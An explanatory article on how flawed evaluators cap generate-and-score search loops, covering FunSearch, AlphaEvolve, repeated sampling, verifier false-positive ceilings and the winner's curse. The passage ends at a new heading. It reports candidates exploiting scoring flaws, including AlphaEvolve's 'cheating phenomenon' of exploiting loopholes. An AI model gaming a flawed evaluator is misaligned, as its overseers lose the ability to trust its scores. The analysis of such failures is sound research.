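# How Evaluator Flaws Limit What AI Search Loops Can Achieve

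## How a generate-and-score loop works and what can limit it

A generate-and-score loop draws many candidate solutions to a problem from a language model, checks each one automatically and keeps the best. Researchers use these loops to look for new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, and companies use them to tune chips, databases and data centres. The results can be much better than what the same model produces in a single attempt. But the automatic check is almost never perfect, and a loop that tries a million candidates will eventually find some that score well only because the check is flawed. The quality of the results therefore depends on both the model and the check, and it isn't obvious which will limit them first.

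FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, is a clear example of this loop. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, three positions to a side, such that no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. The researchers wrote a fixed program that builds a set greedily, starting with nothing and repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. They left the function that assigns the priorities for the loop to write, as follows.

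1. The prompt shows the model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and then the header of a new version with no body.
2. The model writes the body.
3. The evaluation harness, the code that runs a candidate and measures it, executes the completed program and counts the points in the resulting set. That count is the score.
4. The harness discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid set. Every other program goes into a database with its score.
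5. The database draws two programs for the next prompt, favouring high scorers and short ones.

The model is the generator, each program it writes is a candidate, and the scoring code is the evaluator. An evaluator that only accepts or rejects is called a verifier. The database also keeps its programs in separate populations, or islands, so that one early idea does not spread to all of them. Every four hours, it deletes every program in the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the top program from a surviving one. Starting from a function that gave every point the same priority, this loop found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

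### Sampling and evolving

FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from a fairly small, fast model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reduces the cycle to six lines of code: pick a parent program and some others from the database, build a prompt, get an edit from the model, apply it, run the evaluator, and store the result. FunSearch evolved one Python function of ten or twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and its prompts can include equations, papers and the results of earlier runs. Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples, it can use more compute to evaluate each one, up to about 100 compute-hours. FunSearch needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve saves compute by running easy tests first and giving the harder ones only to candidates that do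 well. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively.

A loop can also run without feedback. In independent repeated sampling, the generator gets the same prompt every time, and the evaluator picks from the samples at the end. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this form on mathematics and coding tasks with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Its main measure is coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one sample is correct. Coverage *c* rose smoothly with the number of samples *k*, and for most models and tasks it roughly followed *c* ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*), with *a* and *b* fitted to the data.

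The evidence is mixed on whether evolution adds much to plain sampling. When Novikov and colleagues removed it from AlphaEvolve, so that every prompt contained the same initial program, results got worse on both tasks they tried. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave plain sampling and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, the same $20 budget on nine mathematical problems. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A variant that put random earlier programs into the prompt, without favouring high scorers, did so on six. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, both simple methods 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve's lead is weak evidence for evolution, because ShinkaEvolve is also evolutionary and came last. AlphaEvolve's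 budget is unknown and was probably much larger, and its prompts probably held more expert knowledge.

### Why a loop can beat the model inside it

For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A few lines of code can count the points in a cap set and confirm that no three lie on a line, but decades of work had failed to find a record set. A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if a fast, reliable check discards its wrong answers.

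If each sample is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries therefore has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500. In experiments by Brown and colleagues on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that each come with tests, one open model solved 15.9% of the bugs with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

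Evolution can in principle do better still, because it only needs each step to be likely enough, not the whole solution. Suppose, for illustration, that an improvement takes 15 separate changes, as many as the mutations behind one of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication programs, and that the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. The probability that a single independent sample contains all 15 is 10⁻¹⁵. Finding them one after another takes about 150 samples, provided that the score rises a little after each change. For this reason, Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch for problems with a graded score and exclude theorem proving, where they saw no rich enough signal of partial success.

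Real runs seem to improve in fewer steps than this description suggests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each and traced every winning program back to its starting point. The median chain had six links on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

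All of this assumes that the evaluator can identify the good candidate. Brown and colleagues also ran a small Llama model on competition mathematics without an automatic checker. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model trained to grade answers), the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The samples nearly always included a correct answer, but neither method could reliably select it.

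### The terms, on a sorting program

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts any list of numbers. The evaluator runs each candidate program on three lists, [3, 1, 2], [9, 7] and [4, 8, 1], and counts how many it sorts correctly. That count, from 0 to 3, is the candidate's *proxy score*. Its *true quality* is how well it sorts lists in general. Nobody can test every list, but an independent, stricter check, such as ten thousand random lists of up to a thousand numbers, can estimate true quality.

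One candidate goes through the list twice, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Two passes are enough to sort any list of three numbers, so it scores 3 out of 3, but it correctly sorts only about 0.4% of randomly ordered lists of ten different numbers. This candidate is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the evaluator accepts. (A false negative is a correct program that the evaluator rejects, for example because it runs slightly too long.) Another candidate looks at the first number and returns one of three stored answers, without sorting anything. It is an *exploit*, a candidate whose high proxy score comes from a flaw in the evaluator. The term doesn't imply intent, and the two-pass program is also an exploit, since it passes only because the test lists are short.

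*Search pressure* is how strongly the loop selects on the proxy score, and it grows with the number of candidates and the rounds of selection. With ten samples from a decent model, the winner is probably an ordinary sorting routine. If the score also rewards speed and the loop draws a million samples, the program with the stored answers has a good chance of winning because it does almost no work. Counting calls to the model can understate the pressure. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve mostly to evolve programs that themselves search for a construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One call to the model can then set off millions of quick trials against the same scoring rule, so AlphaEvolve's thousands of samples do not necessarily mean less search pressure than FunSearch's million.

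The *ceiling* is the highest true quality that a search can reach with a given generator and evaluator, however long it runs. Suppose that of every hundred programs the model writes, six sort properly and two pass the three lists without sorting properly. A loop that returns the first program to pass will return a working one three times in four, and allowing it a billion samples would not change that rate. Adding a list of fifty numbers to the test would raise the ceiling, and so would using a model that writes good programs more often.

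Proxy scores can also diverge from true quality in real runs. Pelleriti and colleagues took contest problems on which a loop sees only a public score and rescored the successive best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four evolutionary systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their public scores improved but their private scores did not. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points. The sample is small (30 pairs of runs and problems), and the two measures do not always diverge. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres by scoring candidates in a simulator. The rule also performed well on unseen workloads and in the data centres themselves, where Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's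 computing resources.

### Three ways for an evaluator to be wrong

*Accepting wrong answers* is a flaw of pass-or-fail checks with gaps, like the three short lists. Independent sampling does not steer the generator towards the gaps, but some wrong candidates still pass. The important quantity is how often they pass compared with correct ones.

*Random error in a score* arises when the same candidate gets a different number each time it is scored. For example, a sorting program's measured running time varies on a busy computer. Among thousands of candidates, the top one therefore ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they used loops to design scaffolds, which are programs that chain several model calls to answer a question. Noisy scores led every automated search to pick a scaffold that was worse than a simple majority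 vote. Measuring the top candidates again shows how much of their advantage was luck.

*Systematic flaws* give a candidate the same wrong score every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal them. An evolutionary loop can also favour candidates that exploit them. A candidate that benefits slightly from a flaw scores slightly higher, enters the next prompt, and becomes the starting point for candidates that benefit more. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind in AlphaEvolve, which exploited loopholes in the problem set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

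### What might set the limit

Evaluator error is only one possible reason a loop stops improving. Another is that the generator may never produce what is needed. Brown and colleagues sampled the Pythia models, which had little training on code, 10,000 times for each programming contest problem and got no correct programs, so no evaluator could have helped. AlphaEvolve's limit is much higher, according to Georgiev and colleagues. They say it does well at constructions already within reach of current mathematics but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

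Evaluation also takes time and money. Each candidate must be run, so the computing cost grows in proportion to the number of model calls. A typical FunSearch set-up used 15 processes to sample from the model and 150 to evaluate the results. The loop may not run at all if a check requires a laboratory experiment. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

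The way people pose the problem may also matter more than it seems. On one inequality from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried stopped at 0.3521, the figure AlphaEvolve had reached. When they rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes produced far better constructions after merely being told that one of a certain size existed. They report that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Much of that work is evaluator design. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service, and according to Google Cloud's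 *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the company supplies the models, the program database and the prompt sampler, while the customer provides the evaluator.

The claim to test against these rivals is that evaluator flaws, not model quality, limit what such loops can achieve. Taken strictly, it predicts that repairing the evaluator would raise the ceiling but using a better model would not. The claim is not true by definition, because either change raises the ceiling in the sorting example. It has to be about which of the two limits these loops in practice, and the early evidence is mixed. Novikov and colleagues say that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models but that AlphaEvolve does gain from better ones.

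Whether evaluators limit what a loop can achieve matters to anyone judging what a modest model can do. In 2024 Brown and colleagues let a cheap open model try each SWE-bench Lite problem five times. It solved 29.62% of them for about $11, while a single try by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved 26.70% for about $51. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source loop, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and good results for the money from openly available models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. If evaluators determine how far a loop can get, testing a model once per question will badly underrate what it can do for someone with a good evaluator, and a high score from a loop with a poor evaluator will overrate it.

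## How false positives cap repeated sampling against pass-or-fail checks

In the sorting example, a loop that returns the first program to pass returns a working one three times in four, and drawing more samples does not change that rate. A similar limit applies whenever a loop draws independent samples and returns one that a verifier accepts. For a single task, this limit is easy to calculate.

### The ceiling for one task

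Let *p* be the chance that a sample is correct, *t* the chance that a correct sample passes the verifier, and *f* the chance that a wrong sample passes. Each new sample is correct and passes with probability *pt*, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. In every other case the verifier rejects it and the loop draws again, with exactly the same probabilities as before. The first sample to pass is therefore correct with probability

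*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

whether it was the second draw or the two-millionth.

The number of samples, *K*, affects only the chance that something passes. A single sample passes with probability *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the loop returns a correct answer within *K* samples with probability (*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*K*). Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds for a loop that draws all *K* samples first and then picks at random among those that passed.

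Suppose that the model gets a task right 5% of the time, that every correct answer passes (*t* = 1) and that 2% of wrong answers pass (*f* = 0.02). The ceiling is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 72.5%. The loop approaches it like this:

| Samples | Model has written a correct answer | Loop returns a correct answer | Loop returns a wrong answer | Loop returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
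| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 70.4% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |

With ten samples, the loop returns a correct answer almost as often as it would with a perfect verifier. Iyengar proves that the shortfall is at most *K* × *f*, so when *f* is small, the loop loses few correct answers in the first few samples. By 100 samples, the model has almost certainly written a correct answer, but the loop returns a wrong one in more than a quarter of runs.

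The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. If the model is right only once in a thousand tries and *f* is still 0.02, the ceiling is 4.8%. A correct answer takes 1,000 samples on average to appear, while a wrong answer that passes appears about once every 50 samples, so the wrong one usually comes first. A loop that reaches this ceiling is still wrong about 95% of the time, even though its success rate is almost 50 times that of the model alone.

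### What raises the ceiling

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after passing = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*.

The verifier multiplies the generator's starting odds by *t*/*f*. In the example, multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 50 gives about 2.6 to 1, or 72.5%. Halving *f* raises this ceiling to 84.0%, and doubling *p* raises it to 84.7%. A ceiling therefore does not show that the verifier is at fault, because the result depends on the product of the generator's odds and the verifier's ratio. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly concludes that, for sampling methods more generally, how far a method falls short depends jointly on the generator's coverage and the verifier's errors.

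If *f* is exactly zero, the ceiling is 100% for any model that sometimes produces a correct answer that passes the check. Otherwise, the generator would have to stop making mistakes altogether to reach that ceiling, which is unrealistic.

If the false positive rate *f* is zero, false negatives only slow the search, because the loop can keep sampling until a correct answer passes. When *f* is above zero, they also lower the ceiling, because each extra draw after a rejected correct answer is another chance for a wrong one to pass. Halving *t*, the rate at which the check accepts correct answers, lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling *f*. False negatives also hurt when the loop can draw only a few samples. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real bugs, filtering a single attempt through a model-based verifier cut the success rate from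 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

The value of *f* depends on both the verifier and the generator. A fixed set of tests gives the same wrong program the same verdict every time (unless the tests are flaky), so *f* measures how often this generator's wrong programs pass. A different model makes different mistakes, so changing the generator can change *f*.

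### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the cost of a wrong answer

Most loops work on tasks of varying difficulty, so the average success rate per try can overstate how many tasks repeated sampling will solve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per try on a sample of 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar finds that ten tries solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

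For the same reason, wrong answers make up a growing share of what a loop accepts as it draws more samples. The language model solves most easy tasks in the first attempt or two, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where *p* and therefore the ceiling are low. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model that divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of short programming problems, 58% of tasks in this simple model are easy and Llama gets them right 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. Every correct program passes the check, and so do a quarter of wrong programs. The table applies these values to tasks still unsolved at each attempt.

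| Attempt | Chance the task is hard | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 58% |

The model and the tests stay the same between attempts, but each failure is evidence that the task is hard. With unlimited attempts, the overall share of programs the loop returns that are wrong rises from 16% to 28%.

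If wrong answers carry no penalty, further sampling is still worthwhile, because the number of tasks with a correct answer keeps growing. But a program with a hidden bug is often worse than no program. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one carries a penalty of *C*, and returning nothing scores 0. Another attempt is then worth making only if the chance that it produces a correct program that passes is more than *C* times the chance that it produces a wrong one that passes. With *C* = 1, the second attempt in the table is worth making (25.7% against 18.6%) and the third is not, so the best *K* is 2. With *C* = 2 the best *K* is 1, and with *C* = 10 even the first attempt is not worth making.

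This result depends on the mix of tasks. On one task of known difficulty, every attempt has the same expected value, so the loop should either continue until an attempt passes or never start. The best *K* is finite because which tasks are hard isn't known in advance and can be inferred only from failed attempts.

When many tasks share a budget, the order of attempts also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares working on each task until it is solved with giving every unsolved task one attempt before returning to any of them. It proves that taking turns solves more tasks at any budget, since no single hard task can use up the samples. It also proves that this advantage holds with an imperfect verifier, provided that correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. Taking turns directs a limited budget first to the tasks where a passing answer is most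 likely to be right, but it does not raise the ceiling on any task.

### The evidence from HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that each come with a few unit tests. They used these tests as the verifier and HumanEval+, which adds further hidden tests to the same problems, as the stricter check. A program that passed the original tests counted as correct if it also passed the extended tests, and as a false positive if it didn't. For each model they used at least 200 samples per problem, and 1,000 for one weak model that often produced nothing that passed. They repeated the comparison on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, with 50 samples per task.

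One false positive came from a problem that required a function to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model's function also rounded each number down to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another false positive sorted number words such as "three" and "one" correctly but dropped repeats. False positives also tended to be worse code in other respects, breaking more of the naming and commenting rules in the prompt.

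Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unverified attempt by GPT-4o. Those models could not have matched GPT-4o with these tests, even with unlimited samples.

This complicates a result Brown and colleagues reported the same year, in which a cheap model with several attempts beat stronger models with one. They counted a software bug as solved if a patch passed its tests, so any false positive counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have seen the gap in their own results if they had used the same tests to select programs and to grade them. The cheap model's lead may still be real, but Brown and colleagues did not check it against stricter tests in that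 comparison.

To estimate how many samples are worth drawing when wrong answers carry a penalty, Stroebl and colleagues shuffled the 200 samples for each problem 1,000 times and computed the average reward at every *K* up to 200. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best *K* was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The best *K* varied widely with the model and the penalty. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of false positives grew slowly, and the best *K* was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why these models differed. They also had no data on how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which could far exceed the value of a correct one in security work and be very small elsewhere.

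There are other reasons the results may not generalize. The problems are short, people wrote the tests, and the strongest model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The researchers did not check whether models had seen the original tests in training, and such exposure could inflate false positives. The effect came largely from problems with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems the researchers kept, and the link between weak models and false positives was stronger on those 70.

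The stricter, extended tests also have flaws. On 28 MBPP problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared very large numbers. The researchers removed those problems, along with others where programs failed the original tests but passed the extended ones. If the extended tests still let some incorrect programs pass, they undercount false positives.

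### Later tests of the ceiling

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is a different quantity from *f*. This share depends on *p*, so a model with a lower *p* will have a higher share even if its wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests. Their result therefore doesn't show whether weak models' errors are especially likely to pass.

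Iyengar measured *f* itself, on the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and found that it rises with the strength of the model. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by *f* (a correlation of 0.97). Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, which concerned a different quantity that falls as models get stronger. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are more likely to pass.

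The odds formula can illustrate the effect if we treat the benchmark as a single task and suppose that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 87%. Replacing the weak model with the strong one multiplies the starting odds by about 60. But if *f* rises from 1.5% to 31% with the same tests, their contribution, *t*/*f*, falls by a factor of about 21. The odds after passing are then only about three times better, and the ceiling rises from 88% to 96%. If *f* had stayed at 1.5%, the ceiling would have reached 99.8%.

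It isn't clear why *f* rises so steeply. Strong models may make subtler errors, or they may solve nearly all the problems with clear descriptions and thorough tests, so that most of their remaining mistakes are on problems with weak tests. In either case, a value of *f* measured with one generator can't be applied to a better one. Verifiers that return a score offer a partial remedy because, unlike pass-or-fail tests, they have a threshold that can be adjusted. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed more of a larger model's wrong answers than a smaller model's at a fixed threshold. The difference disappeared after he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed.

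The formula has had mixed success at forecasting results with thousands of samples. Using a simulated verifier with known error rates, Iyengar fitted the formula to 32 samples per problem and predicted success at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. A power law fitted to the same early results kept predicting growth and missed by 7.6 points. The gap was much smaller when Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against real tests for competitive programming problems, where the formula missed by 2.1 points and the power law by 2.8. Few wrong programs passed the public tests on most of those problems, but a great many passed on a few. An average ceiling can therefore hide a small group of tasks on which the loop is nearly always wrong.

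The formula also extends to verifiers with an adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold lowers *f*, and usually *t* as well, and plotting *t* against *f* at every threshold gives a ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that with unlimited samples the ceiling depends only on the strictest end of this curve. The odds formula gives the ceiling, with the slope of the curve at that end in place of *t*/*f*. Returning the highest-scoring sample has the same ceiling as returning the first one above a very strict threshold. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the ceiling is 100%.

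Results with a few samples are therefore a poor guide to results with many. A loop with a small budget has to accept most of the answers it generates, so its success depends on how the verifier scores mediocre ones. With a large budget, success depends on the few answers with the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the verifier, any performance observed at small budgets is consistent with eventual accuracy close to zero or close to 100%. On a test set of school mathematics problems, they had a small Qwen3 model write the answers and two larger ones score them. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small budgets, but a clear gap opened as the number of samples grew.

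They also used measured curves to predict accuracy on individual questions, and the predictions fitted closely. But the curves and the simulated results came from the same 1,000 answers per question, so the close fit confirms the mathematics more than it tests forecasting. Published tests still provide little evidence about the size of *f* for the strongest models of 2026 on long tasks. Iyengar's HumanEval samples come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and Dorner and colleagues used small open models to generate answers.

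### Faults in widely used tests

The problem predates current language models. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 competitive-programming system, used test cases to filter its samples and kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. At that scale, even a very small *f* lets through many wrong programs. Its dataset, CodeContests, has more thorough tests than earlier collections, so fewer wrong solutions pass. A program generated many of the extra tests by altering the inputs of existing ones.

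Those extra tests introduced false negatives. When Brown and colleagues ran them on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, at least one solution failed for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some altered inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by supplying a zero where the description specifies a positive number. Other problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. A correct program then passes only if it happens to produce the expected output, so *t* can be very low however good the model is. These CodeContests cases come close to one that Stroebl and colleagues consider possible, in which a verifier rejects every correct solution to a task. They say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

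SWE-bench Lite, the set of real software bugs, had a different fault. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of its problems have tests that give inconsistent results on the same patch, and sometimes reject the dataset's own reference solution. In two of these problems, the reference solution sorts the items of a Python set, which has no fixed order. Some of the model's patches don't sort them, so they pass only when the items happen to come out in the right order. Repeated sampling gives such patches many chances to pass, though removing the affected problems changed the headline result little.

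### Where the formula stops applying

The ceiling assumes that the generator, the verifier and the three probabilities stay fixed during the search, and that samples are independent. Language models often produce repeated outputs, and a program that has failed a fixed test will fail it again. Iyengar notes that his formula does not model duplicates or near-duplicates, so it may be biased for large numbers of samples.

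The ceiling depends on the verifier. Adding a second check helps if it catches wrong answers that the first one misses. Comparing the accepted candidates before choosing one helps under the same condition, since the comparison acts as another check.

Retraining the generator on its accepted answers may not raise the limit. Dorner and colleagues consider training that rewards a model for passing the verifier and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal model produces the same answers that the loop would have accepted, in the same proportions. Its accuracy on a single attempt therefore equals the old ceiling, and because all its answers pass, sampling from it again with the same verifier gains nothing. Real training only approximates this optimum, and what a model learns on some tasks may carry over to others in ways that the proof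 does not cover.

Some searches check partial solutions, for example after each step of a mathematical argument, so the verifier's errors can accumulate. If a verifier keeps a sound partial solution 98% of the time at each of 50 steps, the complete solution survives only 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier of this kind can grow during generation until standard methods fail badly.

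Evolutionary loops depart furthest from the assumptions because earlier candidates shape later prompts. As the run goes on, the generator may write correct programs more often. If it writes more exploits instead, *f* rises, and the ceiling calculated at the start is too high.

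## Why the top scorer on a noisy evaluation is overrated

Many loops score each candidate numerically, for example by the share of test questions it answers correctly, and keep the highest scorer rather than stopping at the first candidate that passes. Like the running times of the sorting programs, these scores contain random error. A prompt that gets 12 of 16 questions right might get only 10 of another 16. The winner is partly lucky, so its score is too high on average, even if no candidate exploits a flaw and the errors of all the candidates average out to zero.

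Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the same effect in business decisions. A manager who takes estimates at face value and picks the project with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

### How much of the lead is real

Suppose that the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that scoring adds an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation *e*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). When a loop scores *K* candidates, the winner's score exceeds that of the average candidate by

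measured lead = κ_K × √(*s*² + *e*²),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner's expected true lead is smaller:

true lead = measured lead × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

The last fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If *s* is 2 percentage points and *e* is 5, that share is 4/29, or about 14%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so using sixteen times as many items reduces *e* from 5 to 1.25.

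| Candidates | Test length | Error *e* | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1× | 5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1× | 5 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 1× | 5 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 4× | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16× | 1.25 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The last three rows use the same number of item evaluations. Testing 64 candidates on the short test gives the same true lead as testing four on the long one, but the measured lead is five times as large on the short test as on the long one. Testing 16 candidates on a test of intermediate length gives a larger true lead than either.

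In this model, more search never makes the winner worse on average. With a million candidates, the top scorer on the short test would show a lead of about 26 points, of which 3.6 would be real, while a perfect test would find a candidate with a true lead of 9.7. Random error of this kind slows the search and exaggerates the winner's lead, but it does not limit how good the winner can eventually become.

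Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their simulations, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. They correct for the curse by adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which in this example means multiplying each measured lead by 14%. This corrects the reported leads, but it does not change which candidate wins when all scores are equally noisy.

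### When the winner has to beat the current version

Many loops improve an existing program or prompt, so a candidate must beat the current version, not just the average candidate. If most changes do harm, the best of four may still be worse than the current version. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) consider a single change whose true effect is a loss of exactly *e*. It scores higher than the current version only if the error is large enough to hide the loss, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53*e*. If *e* is 5 points, the change then appears to gain 2.6 points on average when it really loses 5.

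Hu and Tang also give the best rule for a single decision when the errors are independent. If the average true effect of a proposed change is μ, the loop should accept the top candidate only when its measured gain exceeds −μ*e*²/*s*². Suppose the average change lowers true performance by 3 points and *s* is again 2. With *e* at 5, the loop should reject any candidate whose measured gain is below about 19 points. With sixteen times as many test items, the threshold falls to 1.2 points. The usual greedy rule, which accepts any positive measured gain, is best only if changes are neutral on average.

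In practice, the candidates' errors are not fully independent, because a loop compares all of them with the same current version on the same items. An error that all the candidates share does not affect which one scores highest, so it should not count towards *e* in the formula for the lead. It does distort the comparison with the current version.

### Measuring the curse in self-improving prompts

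Hu and Tang tested these ideas on loops in which small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The starting instruction is a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and switches to the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. The tasks are sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Another 600 items, held out from the search, provide an estimate of true quality.

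In exploratory runs, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average later rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse.

They used these runs to check the formula by choosing winners on one part of the held-out set and measuring their true lead on the rest. When they chose winners using 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead was real. Across all settings and test lengths, the formula's estimate of the real share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. The average error fell to 3.4 points when they replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites. This checks the noise model but is not a forecast, because the inputs came from the same runs as the results.

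A harder test used estimates from pilot runs to predict how far separate loops would overstate the changes they accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 items, they were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 items, they were 0.1 and 1.3. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

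For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the first run and repeated each loop with eight random seeds in four settings. They measured *inflation*, a candidate's score on the items used for selection minus its score on held-out items. Inflation at the end of a run was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the 16-item loops raised scores on the selection items by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

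A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC. Going from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger set made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

### Why stricter acceptance did not help

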